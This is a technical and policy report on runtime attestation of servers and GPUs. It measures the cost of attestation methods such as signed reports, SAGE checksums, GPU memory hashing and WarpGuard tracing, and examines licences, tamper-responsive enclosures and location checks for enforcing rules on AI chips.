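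Keylime also has an experimental "push" mode for machines that the verifier cannot reach, such as those behind a firewall. The machine contacts the verifier, receives a nonce and sends its evidence, every 60 seconds by default, according to Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation*. The verifier stops accepting reports from a machine that has been silent for five times the verifier's checking interval. This limit is ten seconds by default, so an operator who keeps both defaults will lock out an honest machine unless the verifier tells it to report sooner. To recover, the machine has to register again or an administrator has to reactivate it.

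### Intervals in recent systems

There is no standard interval. *ESAU* (2026), a design for attesting large groups of small networked devices, finds no practical rule in earlier studies and considers Keylime's two-second interval too short for such networks. It settles on 30 minutes to an hour. If each check takes a new measurement at an unpredictable time, the chance of catching a five-minute change is about 17% with 30-minute checks and 8% with hourly checks.

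*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that re-attests each confidential virtual machine about every 72 minutes. The formula's result for this interval, 6.9%, would be misleading because the hash in a TDX report covers the virtual machine's initial contents. A new report would not reveal a temporary change to a program inside the machine unless software there had measured the change and added it to the report.

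Two recent projects try to supply that missing evidence. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) observe that attestation of confidential virtual machines is limited to boot-time measurements, and propose letting each verifier set a policy for what the machine must prove after boot. Mao and Chang's *PS-UIE* (2026) focuses on ordinary programs inside the virtual machine. Their system controls which executable files may run and gives the customer evidence of this. Such measurements would add new information to the 72-minute checks.

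A verifier can also re-attest a device when something looks wrong. *MADEA* (2025) criticises fixed schedules for wasting a device's resources while leaving gaps that malware can use. It monitors network traffic and attests a device whose traffic looks suspicious. This can shorten the gap considerably, but only if the malware communicates over the network.

MADEA treats a clean attestation as a sign that the traffic was harmless and adds the pattern to its list of accepted behaviour. If the malware erased itself before the check, the system would ignore the same traffic next time. A RATA-style record would prevent this mistake for malware that modifies program memory, since the attestation would show that the program had changed.

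For an urgent decision, the time since the last check may matter more than the average interval. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) studies communication between vehicles and roadside equipment, where the time available for a decision depends on the physical situation. It examines whether an attestation result is still valid when a decision relies on it. A data centre could likewise require a new measurement just before it releases a valuable key, and check less often during routine work. This would shorten the measurement-to-report window for the key release.

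## What does runtime measurement cost on an accelerator?

Depending on the method, runtime measurement can add almost no time or make a program several times slower. A signed report from a confidential virtual machine and its GPU takes about 1.2 seconds, or 0.03% of an hour. Hashing the whole memory of a 48 GB card would probably take about half a second. Tracing the path a program takes through its code adds far more time. In tests on eight image-processing models, even the faster form of tracing made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower.

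The methods that add more overhead provide different evidence. A newly signed report may contain old hashes, while rehashing memory records its state at that moment. Of the three methods, only tracing can reveal unmodified code running in the wrong order.

### A signed report in 1.18 seconds

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) timed attestation on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H200, a 141 GB GPU from the same generation as the H100. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 1.1611 seconds from when the virtual machine began collecting evidence about itself and the GPU to when it received the verifier's answer. Attesting the application inside the virtual machine added 0.0147 seconds, for a total of about 1.18 seconds.

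The application figure is a minimum because the test program did nothing except exit, and a real program would take longer to hash. Its published standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds must be a misprint, since 100 positive times with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.147 seconds, but the error hardly affects the total.

Almost none of the 1.18 seconds is network delay, because the verifier ran on the same server as the virtual machine and Schambach and colleagues had stored Intel's certificates there in advance. The total includes the verifier's work, but they skipped the usual check of the server's signature because the server was a pre-production model that Intel's software could not verify. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise. They report only the total, which doesn't show how much of the time the processor, the GPU and the verifier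 each took.

They also did not test whether a request slows down work already running on the GPU. In the worst case all work stops during the check, and an hourly check costs

1.1758 s ÷ 3,600 s ≈ 0.03%

of the GPU's time. If network delays and the missing checks doubled the duration, the cost would still be below 0.07%.

For a company with 100,000 GPUs, hourly checks mean about 28 reports a second. The table assumes that each GPU needs its own 1.18-second check and that the company spreads the checks evenly:

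| Time between checks | Share of GPU time lost | Reports per second | GPUs stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.03% | 28 | 33 |
| 5 minutes | 0.39% | 333 | 392 |
| 1 minute | 2.0% | 1,667 | 1,960 |

A few servers should be able to verify 28 reports a second. Checking every GPU on the hour would be harder because 100,000 requests would arrive at once.

Running the GPU in confidential mode adds much more overhead than attesting it. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with and without confidential computing. The throughput overhead was 62.8% when the server handled one request at a time and 35.0% when it handled 64 together. The main cause is the extra copying and encryption of data between the virtual machine and the GPU. This overhead is present even if nobody requests an attestation report.

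Reports therefore have low enough overhead to request often, but on this generation of GPU, requesting them more often probably does not produce newer firmware measurements.

### A timed checksum on the GPU

SAGE checks the code on a GPU that has no attestation hardware. A small program on the GPU computes a checksum of its own code, and a verifier checks both the checksum and how long it took to compute. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) built SAGE for NVIDIA's A100, which came out before the company's confidential GPUs.

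The verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the same machine. A check goes through these steps:

1. The verifier copies the checksum program to the GPU, sends it random numbers and starts a timer.
2. The program reads its own code in an order that depends on those numbers, and mixes each piece it reads into the checksum.
3. The verifier calculates the right answer independently. It accepts the GPU only if the checksum is correct and arrived on time.
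4. The verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key, which they use to protect the customer's code and data on the way to the GPU.
5. The checksum program starts the customer's program directly, so that no other program can take its place.

The time limit is necessary because an attacker could alter the checksum program and keep a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To get the right answer, the altered program would have to redirect its reads to the clean copy, which takes extra instructions. The original program already uses nearly all of the GPU's processing capacity, so the extra instructions would make the checksum take longer.

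In the tests, an honest checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. About one honest check in 200 would also exceed the limit, and the verifier would have to repeat it.

A half-second pause every hour would use 0.014% of the GPU's time. Calculating the expected answer on the processor took much longer, at 21.6 seconds on an AMD server and 102 seconds on an Intel one. An Intel server that checked eight GPUs one after another would need almost 14 minutes of processor time for each round. The verifier chooses the random numbers, so in principle it could calculate the answers in advance.

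The half-second result also comes from a version that lacks one of SAGE's defences. In the full design, the program keeps using the current checksum to rewrite one of its own instructions. This is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered program that computes the checksum of a clean copy. But the A100 has no command for clearing old instructions from its cache, so the program has to push them out by running a very long loop. The GPU then spends much of its time waiting for new instructions, and an attacker could use that time.

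| Version of the checksum | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to calculate the answer (AMD / Intel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-modifying code | 0.49 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| With self-modifying code | 0.13 s | 75% | 10 s / 47 s |
| With self-modifying code and extra work to fill the gaps | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

The last version closes the gap, but the Intel server takes 39 minutes to calculate the answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They believe NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction that clears the cache.

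SAGE also makes strong assumptions. The verifier must know the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed, because a faster GPU would give an attacker time to cheat. SAGE assumes the attacker may control the operating system but cannot change the hardware. It also trusts SGX and the GPU's own firmware, so it cannot replace a signed firmware report. The two could work well together, with the report covering the firmware and SAGE covering the code that runs on top of it.

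It is less clear whether the GPU driver must be trusted. In an earlier version of the paper, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) listed the driver and NVIDIA's supporting software as trusted. The 2023 version drops them from the list, but a customer still has to trust NVIDIA's design, because the paper relies on NVIDIA's guarantee that the driver's normal commands cannot reach memory that a GPU program allocates for itself, and assumes that attackers cannot use undocumented features.

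After the check, the customer's program runs at almost full speed if its tasks are long enough. SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of GPU tasks that took more than 14.24 milliseconds, not counting encryption. The percentage is higher for shorter tasks. For a single short job, the check can take longer than the work. In the 2022 tests, multiplying two large matrices took 215 million clock cycles, and the checksum took 757 million.

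SAGE shows that the GPU started the customer's program from a known state. The customer has to repeat the check before the next computation, because another program could take over the GPU in between. SAGE does not trace what happens during the computation, so it would miss the attack by Guo and colleagues, which hijacks approved code after it has started.

### The minimum time to read a GPU's memory

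SAGE's checksum covers only about half a megabyte. To hash everything in a GPU's memory, a program has to read all of it at least once, which gives a lower bound on the time:

minimum time = memory size ÷ memory bandwidth

Any method that reads every byte of memory takes at least 62.5 milliseconds on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 768 GB/s. The minimum is about 29 milliseconds on the H200, which has 141 GB and a listed bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. A real hash takes longer than these minimums.

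Runtime measurement is slow on an accelerator partly because a secure hash function performs many calculations on every piece of data. The usual way of hashing a large file also works through it in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of things at once, so it does little to speed up a sequential calculation.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) avoids the second problem with a tree of hashes. It divides a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and a separate GPU thread hashes each one. The GPU then hashes the results in pairs until only one value is left. Hashing the largest model tested, the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, and an RTX A6000 GPU was up to 269 times faster.

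If both of those figures refer to the same hash function, SHA-3, the GPU hashed 8.6 GB in about 0.1 seconds. Reading that much data on that card takes at least 0.011 seconds, so hashing took almost nine times that minimum. At the same speed, hashing the card's full 48 GB would take about 0.54 seconds. Doing so every 30 seconds would use 1.8% of the GPU's time.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs argue that memory bandwidth ultimately limits hashing on a GPU. The Sentry result suggests that computation is the tighter limit, at least for SHA-3 on this card. Spoczynski and Melara also say their method takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but they publish no timings to support this. Sentry took about 11 milliseconds per gigabyte.

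The extra memory is less of a problem. Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying the model into one continuous block of memory before hashing it, which needed another 8.6 GB. Hashing it in place needed only 54 MB extra and was usually faster. They also got identical hashes on four types of GPU, so one reference value would work for all four.

Both projects move the hashing onto the GPU partly to shorten the time between checking a model and using it. But Spoczynski and Melara's sample code reads the model file to hash it and then opens the file again to load it. Somebody could replace the file between the two steps, which is the kind of TOCTOU gap the system is meant to remove.

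A new hash is also only as trustworthy as the program that computes it. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's own system is secure and that the attacker tampers with the model before it reaches the GPU. In runtime attestation, the attacker may already control software on the GPU, so the hashing program would need its own protection, such as separate hardware or a check like SAGE's.

### Memory with no correct hash

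Even a fast and well-protected hash is useful only if the verifier knows what value to expect. The verifier can know this for a model's weights, but not for data that changes with every request.

In Schambach and colleagues' test, such data could fill most of the GPU's memory. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B stores each weight in one byte, so the weights take up about 8 GB of the H200's 141 GB. The team set aside 95% of the free memory, roughly 126 GB, for the key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for the text it is processing. A reference value could therefore cover only the weights, about 6% of the memory.

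The verifier could work out what the cache should contain by repeating the whole calculation on another machine with the same inputs. That would roughly double the amount of computation and require access to the users' questions, which confidential computing is supposed to keep private.

Training is harder still, because the weights change at every step. A hash after each step would record which weights existed at that point, and a customer could use it later to detect tampering with a saved copy, but it would not show that the GPU had calculated the step correctly. When a company fine-tunes only part of a model, a tree of hashes saves work because the GPU can reuse the hashes of the unchanged parts.

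### Tracing with WarpGuard

Control-flow attestation gives a verifier evidence of the path that a program took through its code. Lindenmeier and colleagues built WarpGuard to do this for programs that use both a processor and a GPU. It works in five steps:

1. Before the program goes into use, WarpGuard analyses a clean copy on a trusted machine. It divides the code into blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run from start to finish, and draws a graph of the permitted jumps between them.
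2. When the processor launches a task on the GPU, WarpGuard records where in the processor's code the launch came from (the call site), a hash of the GPU code and the number of threads.
3. It inserts a short tracing routine into the GPU code. Full tracing puts one at the start of every block, while function-level tracing puts one only at the start of each function.
4. As the GPU runs, these routines write records of the blocks it enters.
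5. The verifier compares the records with the graph and reports any jump that the graph does not allow.

A GPU can run thousands of threads at a time, so one record per thread would be too many. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore has one thread write a 16-byte record for the whole warp. If the threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs each branch in turn, and one thread from each branch writes a record. This still records every path, and it cuts the number of records by up to a factor of 32.

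The amount of data can still be enormous. One benchmark, a simulation called md, produced 2.52 billion records, or about 40 GB.

Recording the call site lets a verifier detect attacks in which every piece of code is genuine. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses several approved AI models. An attacker could make the robot launch another of these models in place of its obstacle detector, so that the robot usually reports a clear path. The GPU code would have an approved hash and follow a permitted execution path. The verifier could detect the attack only because that model should never start from that point in the CPU code.

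To test the path check, the researchers ran their version of Guo and colleagues' attack on the Jetson Orin Nano, which made one function jump into another that should not have run. Both functions belonged to the approved program, so a list of permitted blocks could not catch the attack. The verifier detected it because the graph had no connection from the end of the first function to the start of the second.

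### How much WarpGuard slows programs down

Lindenmeier and colleagues first ran SPECaccel, a set of scientific programs designed for servers. Even with the smallest workloads, three programs needed more memory than the Jetson had. With full tracing, the others ran 2.4 to 128 times slower, with an average of 39.3.

The paper reports that function-level tracing reduced the range to between 1.2 and 113 times, with an average of 26.7. The upper figure is probably wrong. Full tracing affected spF and swim most, at 128 and 113 times, and function-level tracing reduced these figures to 75 and 70. So 113 is swim's result for full tracing, and the maximum for function-level tracing is more likely to be 75. The average could still be correct, but the paper does not give enough individual results to check it.

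| Program | Normal running time | Slowdown, full tracing | Slowdown, function-level tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| spF | 0.56 s | 128× | 75× |
| swim | 0.25 s | 113× | 70× |
| md | Not given | 9.3× | 1.3× |
| ilbdc | 17.8 s | 2.4× | 1.4× |

The worst results exaggerate the cost for long-running work. WarpGuard has to insert its tracing routines into each piece of GPU code the first time that code runs. For spF, which normally finishes in about half a second, this took 63.7 seconds, almost 90% of the total time with full tracing. For ilbdc, which runs the same GPU code 1,000 times, it took only 0.7 seconds.

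The eight AI models are a better guide to everyday use. They cover tasks such as recognising objects, estimating a person's pose and sharpening images. Full tracing made them 15.5 to 120 times slower, and function-level tracing made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. ResNet-50, an image classifier, handled 20.5 images a second with full tracing and 82.1 with function-level tracing, compared with a calculated speed of about 318 without tracing.

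Full tracing was too slow to use for two of the models. YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, processed one image every four and a half seconds, and the image-sharpening model processed one every three seconds. Each launch produced more than a million records, and neither the part of WarpGuard that collects them nor the verifier could keep up.

Function-level tracing records less, which makes it faster but means it can miss an attack that stays inside one function. Its designers assume that a hijacked program will usually cross from one function to another. The attack they tested did, but an attacker who knew about the tracing would have a reason to stay inside one function.

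These figures may not apply to a data centre. The Jetson's processor and GPU share 8 GB of memory, so the processor can read the trace without copying it. A server would have to move the records from a separate GPU, but would have a much faster processor to check them. Lindenmeier and colleagues say their tools support server GPUs, but they did not test any.

If the results did carry over, a company that traced all its AI work at function level would need 1.9 to 6.9 times as many GPUs to maintain its output. Tracing a random 1% of requests instead would add 0.9% to 5.9% to total computing time, excluding preparation time. But it would have only a 1% chance of catching a single malicious request, so random tracing makes sense mainly against attacks that need many attempts.

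### What the prototype leaves out

The verifier automatically checks only the GPU's path. WarpGuard also collects records from the processor but does not check them, since other systems already do this. For launches, it prints the call sites, hashes and thread counts, which a person has to compare with the expected values. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain how their design would catch a swapped model or a changed thread count, but they did not run those attacks.

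The prototype's hash of the GPU code is also weaker than the design requires. The researchers say in their security analysis that the hash covers every byte of each instruction, but in their description of the software they say it covers only each instruction's position and operation code. If the second account is correct, an attacker could change a number that an instruction uses without changing the hash. The prototype also uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash function not designed to resist deliberate forgery. A secure hash of the complete code would fix both problems.

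WarpGuard depends on the integrity of the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's supporting software. An attacker who controls any of these could turn off the tracing or send false records. That risk may be acceptable inside a confidential virtual machine if the customer has measured all three, but not on a machine whose operator the customer distrusts.

WarpGuard keeps its traces in memory that the monitored program can also write to, so a hijacked program could delete them before the processor collects them. The program would have to find them first, which WarpGuard can make harder by putting them at an unpredictable address. Sending the traces more often gives the attacker less time to delete them, but adds overhead.

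The design does not cover new instructions that an attacker writes into a data area, or attacks that change only data on the GPU, such as a bit flip in a model's weights. It also cannot handle GPU code that software generates at runtime, because there is no graph of that code to compare with. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the most widely used AI frameworks, can both generate such code.

### What hardware could change

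Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing routines. When Lindenmeier and colleagues inserted routines that recorded nothing, the SPECaccel programs ran almost as slowly as they did with full tracing. A more compact record would therefore help little, and a large improvement would need a different way of collecting the trace.

Intel and Arm CPUs can record a program's jumps in hardware, and earlier studies found that this slowed programs by less than 5%. NVIDIA offers no public equivalent for its GPUs. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that a future GPU could write this record directly to protected memory on the CPU side, where a hijacked GPU program could not delete it.

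The other proposal for tracing is a circuit inside the GPU that combines the whole trace into one hash. The GPU would have very little data to send, but a wrong hash would show only that the trace was unexpected, not where it went wrong. The verifier would also need to know every acceptable hash in advance, which is often impossible because a program can take a different path for each input.

They also ask for no-execute protection, which NVIDIA's GPU memory lacks. This would block the injected instructions that WarpGuard cannot detect, though it would not make tracing faster.

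## What can runtime attestation do for rules on AI chips when the owner may cheat?

Attestation can show which firmware a chip was running when it last reported, if the chip took a new measurement. It cannot make the owner keep the chip connected, and a chip that stops reporting gives the verifier no evidence. Proposals for enforcing export conditions, usage limits or international agreements therefore combine attestation with other controls, such as licences that expire, enclosures that react to tampering, and inspectors.

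### When the owner is the adversary

A confidential-computing customer distrusts the company that runs the machine, and can take the data elsewhere if attestation fails. Under a rule on AI chips, the verifier is a regulator or foreign government that distrusts the chip's owner. Withholding a decryption key achieves nothing, because the owner already has the chip, the data and the programs. The owner also controls the power, network and driver, can refuse a firmware update, and has unlimited time to attach a device like the interposer that defeats server memory encryption.

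How much attestation helps depends on whether the owner minds getting caught. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who break the rules openly. A company evading domestic rules would probably be covert and could safely involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might report it. A state secretly evading a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and might have planted a weakness when the chip was designed. Refusing to attest would draw attention to either. A state that has openly abandoned a treaty can ignore the verifier's requests, so only a control inside the chip can restrain it.

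A thief who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one chip, but an owner who wants to train a forbidden model has to defeat the controls on thousands. That would be impractical if each chip took hours of laboratory work, but not if the owner had a firmware exploit that worked on all of them.

### Boot checks, licences and enclosures

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, address the gap between boot and runtime directly. Their on-chip approach relies on firmware that records what the chip does, and that firmware has to be present continuously, not only when somebody checks. They list several ways to show this:

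- A firmware update could remove the option to switch off secure boot, the check that lets only signed firmware start. Manufacturers have tried this before and left exploitable flaws.
- A hardware counter could go up with every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware.
- The verifier could send requests at random times and demand a fast reply, but this may not be possible for chips kept off the network for security.
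- An electricity meter outside the chip could show whether it ran continuously.

The counter is the most useful of these against an owner who disconnects the chip, because it preserves evidence until the chip reports again. But it would not detect a hijack of signed firmware. A meter would show that the chip was working but not which firmware it was running.

A licence limits what a chip can do between reports. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update:

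1. After secure boot, the chip looks for an unused licence with its own device number and the regulator's signature.
2. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the permitted number of clock cycles to its allowance.
3. It subtracts cycles as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, it stops computing until it receives another licence.

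Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about 5.8 days of work at an assumed 2 GHz. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so every restart needs a new licence. Repeated restarts could use up the secure memory for recording licences, which Petrie estimates at tens or hundreds of spare bits. Five years of continuous work would take more than 300 licences of this size, so a chip that uses one bit for each might run out. Larger licences would avoid the problem but let the chip run longer without permission.

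An owner could refuse to install the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty. The owner would then have to attest that the chip's rollback counter had gone up, which prevents a return to the older, unrestricted firmware.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the check to separate hardware. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and enforces the rules, and a secure enclosure protects both. Each licence can specify a minimum firmware version, and the guarantee processor stops the chip if its firmware is too old or it has run too long without a licence. Petrie and Aarne note that with three-month licences, an owner could ignore an update for three months.

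The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so an inspector can see that somebody has opened it, or tamper-responsive, so it reacts by itself. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a breach wipes the key that the chip uses to sign its reports, and can also disable the chip permanently. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough if the owner cheats in secret and expects inspections, but if the owner is willing to cheat openly, the chip has to stop working before the owner can remove the controls.

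| Approach | What it checks at boot | What it does after boot | What happens if the owner stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a trusted execution environment | Software loaded at the start | Signs a record of code and data loaded later | The owner can run other software |
| On-chip verification (Baker and colleagues) | Signed firmware | Tests that the firmware stays present | The verifier investigates |
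| Firmware licensing (Petrie) | Signed firmware, minimum version and licence | Counts cycles and stops at the limit | The chip stops when its licences run out |
| FlexHEG with licences | Signed firmware | Monitors the work and enforces licences inside an enclosure | The chip stops, and may destroy itself if somebody opens the enclosure |

Firmware licensing is the quickest to introduce. Petrie estimated that it could reach existing chips within a year, and public documentation suggests that NVIDIA's H100 has the necessary secure boot and rollback protection. However, an attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to make it accept forged firmware by disturbing its voltage as it checks the signature. Stronger protection takes longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts tamper-proof chips one to five years away. Petrie and Aarne estimate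 that new chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

Most treaty proposals avoid depending on the chip alone. Of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification and three include firmware-based licensing. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips. If the inspectors cannot verify what a chip is doing, the operator switches it off and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off. It is easier to establish from outside that a chip is off than to establish the state of its running firmware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaty verification,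 including on-chip metering and enforcement, are also the least mature.

### A chip that goes silent for a day

Suppose a chip measures its firmware and reports every hour. It reports correctly at 10:00 on Monday, then goes offline until 10:00 on Tuesday, when it sends another correct report.

Without a licence, the verifier knows only that the chip ran approved firmware at those two moments. Between them, the owner might have switched the chip off for repairs, or unplugged the network cable and trained a forbidden model for almost 24 hours. Training the model would require no change to the firmware, because a GPU's report does not cover the programs the GPU runs.

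A journey measurement would not rule out cheating between reports, because it starts again at every cold boot and the owner controls the power. The owner could restart the chip into a vulnerable old version, if rollback protection allows it, and restart it again before Tuesday's report. A permanent count of restarts would show both restarts, but an honest repair might also cause two.

Now suppose that each successful report gives the chip a new licence, valid for six hours as measured by a protected clock. The last licence expires at 16:00 on Monday. If the licence check works, the chip computed for at most six hours and was idle for the other 18, but the verifier still does not know what it computed in those six hours.

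Under a licence that counts cycles, however, a chip with a full allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles could have worked throughout the gap. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an owner can leave a chip idle to save up cycles for later, and suggest requiring usage reports to discourage this.

| | No licence | Six-hour licence | One licence for 10¹⁵ cycles, at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most work possible during the 24-hour gap | 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
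| Most work possible if the chip never reports again | No limit | 6 hours | About 5.8 days |

These limits assume that the owner has no spare licences. Unlike licences with fixed expiry times, cycle licences remain usable until they are spent, so an owner could stockpile them in case the regulator stops issuing more. Petrie proposes requiring attested proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before it gets another.

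The limits also assume the licence check is intact. If the owner hijacks the firmware that enforces it, the chip could run all day and then return the correct hash. The licence therefore still has to be backed by evidence about runtime state, which is one reason for FlexHEG to put the check in a separate processor.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to recover some evidence of what a chip did while offline. The chip could sign a certificate for each piece of work and keep a protected count of the certificates. If the count rose by eight while the chip was offline and the owner handed over only seven certificates, the verifier would know that one was missing.

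The risk from a day without attestation reports depends on how many chips fail to report. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a day. That is 3.5% of the 10²⁶ operations at which a US executive order once required developers to report a model. An owner would need about 29 such days to reach the threshold, so repeated gaps, or simultaneous gaps across many chips, matter more than a gap from one chip.

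Many gaps in reporting will have innocent causes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could send a frequent "all OK" signal and that somebody should investigate when it stops. But they also cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If each interruption stopped one chip's signal, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 54 cases a day at that rate. Inspectors could not visit them all, but an expiring licence would automatically limit every chip that stopped reporting.

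### Fleet software and the Chip Security Act

The measures closest to use in late 2026 concern where chips are rather than what they run. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays.

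Telemetry is weak evidence against a dishonest owner unless the GPU signs it, because the owner controls the server and the driver. The time a chip takes to answer a signal is harder to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip can be at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear closer.

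Unlike a signed boot-time hash, the delay is evidence about the present, because nobody can measure it in advance. But it locates whatever device holds the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access might extract the key. The owner could then leave a copy in an approved data centre and ship the GPU elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, and their small tests achieved up to 100% accuracy.

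The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require safeguards against smuggling on exported AI chips, but not necessarily device attestation. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic audits. It gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them, much as malware can prepare for a measurement at a known time.

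Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations (a company's own declarations, not reports signed by a chip) and location pings. Only the ping option clearly depends on the chip proving its identity. The US semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them.

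The bill had not become law by early December. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, favours pings backed by physical inspections. It expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns of significant shortcomings. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggling operation would have to fool them on many thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive if fooling the checks takes separate physical work on every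 chip, but much less so if one firmware flaw exposes all the keys.

### Outages, privacy and remote shutdown

If the licensing office goes offline, expiring licences will eventually stop every chip it supervises, including those of honest owners. Storing several licences on each chip gives the office time to recover, and owners can deliver licences without connecting the chips to the internet. In the six-hour example, a chip that renews every hour could keep running through an outage of almost five hours. A longer licence would protect the owner better but would also give a cheat more time. Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent fallback mode that lets unlicensed chips run at reduced speed, but nobody could fix a security flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation.

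The privacy objection applies more to rules on use than to rules on location. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance and that companies could lose trade secrets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that location software could not read a chip's workload, and that companies would run the checks and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This is a good answer for location pings, but checking what a model does requires access to code and data. FlexHEG would do that inside the enclosure and release only a signed result, so the owner would have to trust that the guarantee processor has no hidden channel. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the processor's design and checking randomly selected chips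 against it.

The most serious objection is that remote shutdown gives attackers a new target. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that even location tracking risks creating new vulnerabilities. A licensing system adds larger ones, because someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who blocked renewals could stop a country's AI chips. Petrie and Aarne also consider whether a state might hide a sabotage mechanism in the hardware.

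Their main safeguard against misuse of updates is to require signatures from k of n parties, so that no single government can impose new restrictions. Petrie suggests similar shared approval for licences. But refusing to sign a licence, unlike refusing to sign an update, can stop a chip. With n parties and k required signatures, n − k + 1 refusals are enough. If four of five governments must sign, two can shut down the chips. If only two must sign, a shutdown takes four refusals, but a thief needs only two keys to forge licences.

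Baker and colleagues propose a way to avoid giving the verifier a veto. The owner's country would issue licences from a small set of its own chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. The verifier would learn which chips had received permission to run but could not switch any of them off. This suits rivals who would never accept a foreign off switch, but it leaves the verifier unable to shut down the chips of a country that openly breaks the agreement.
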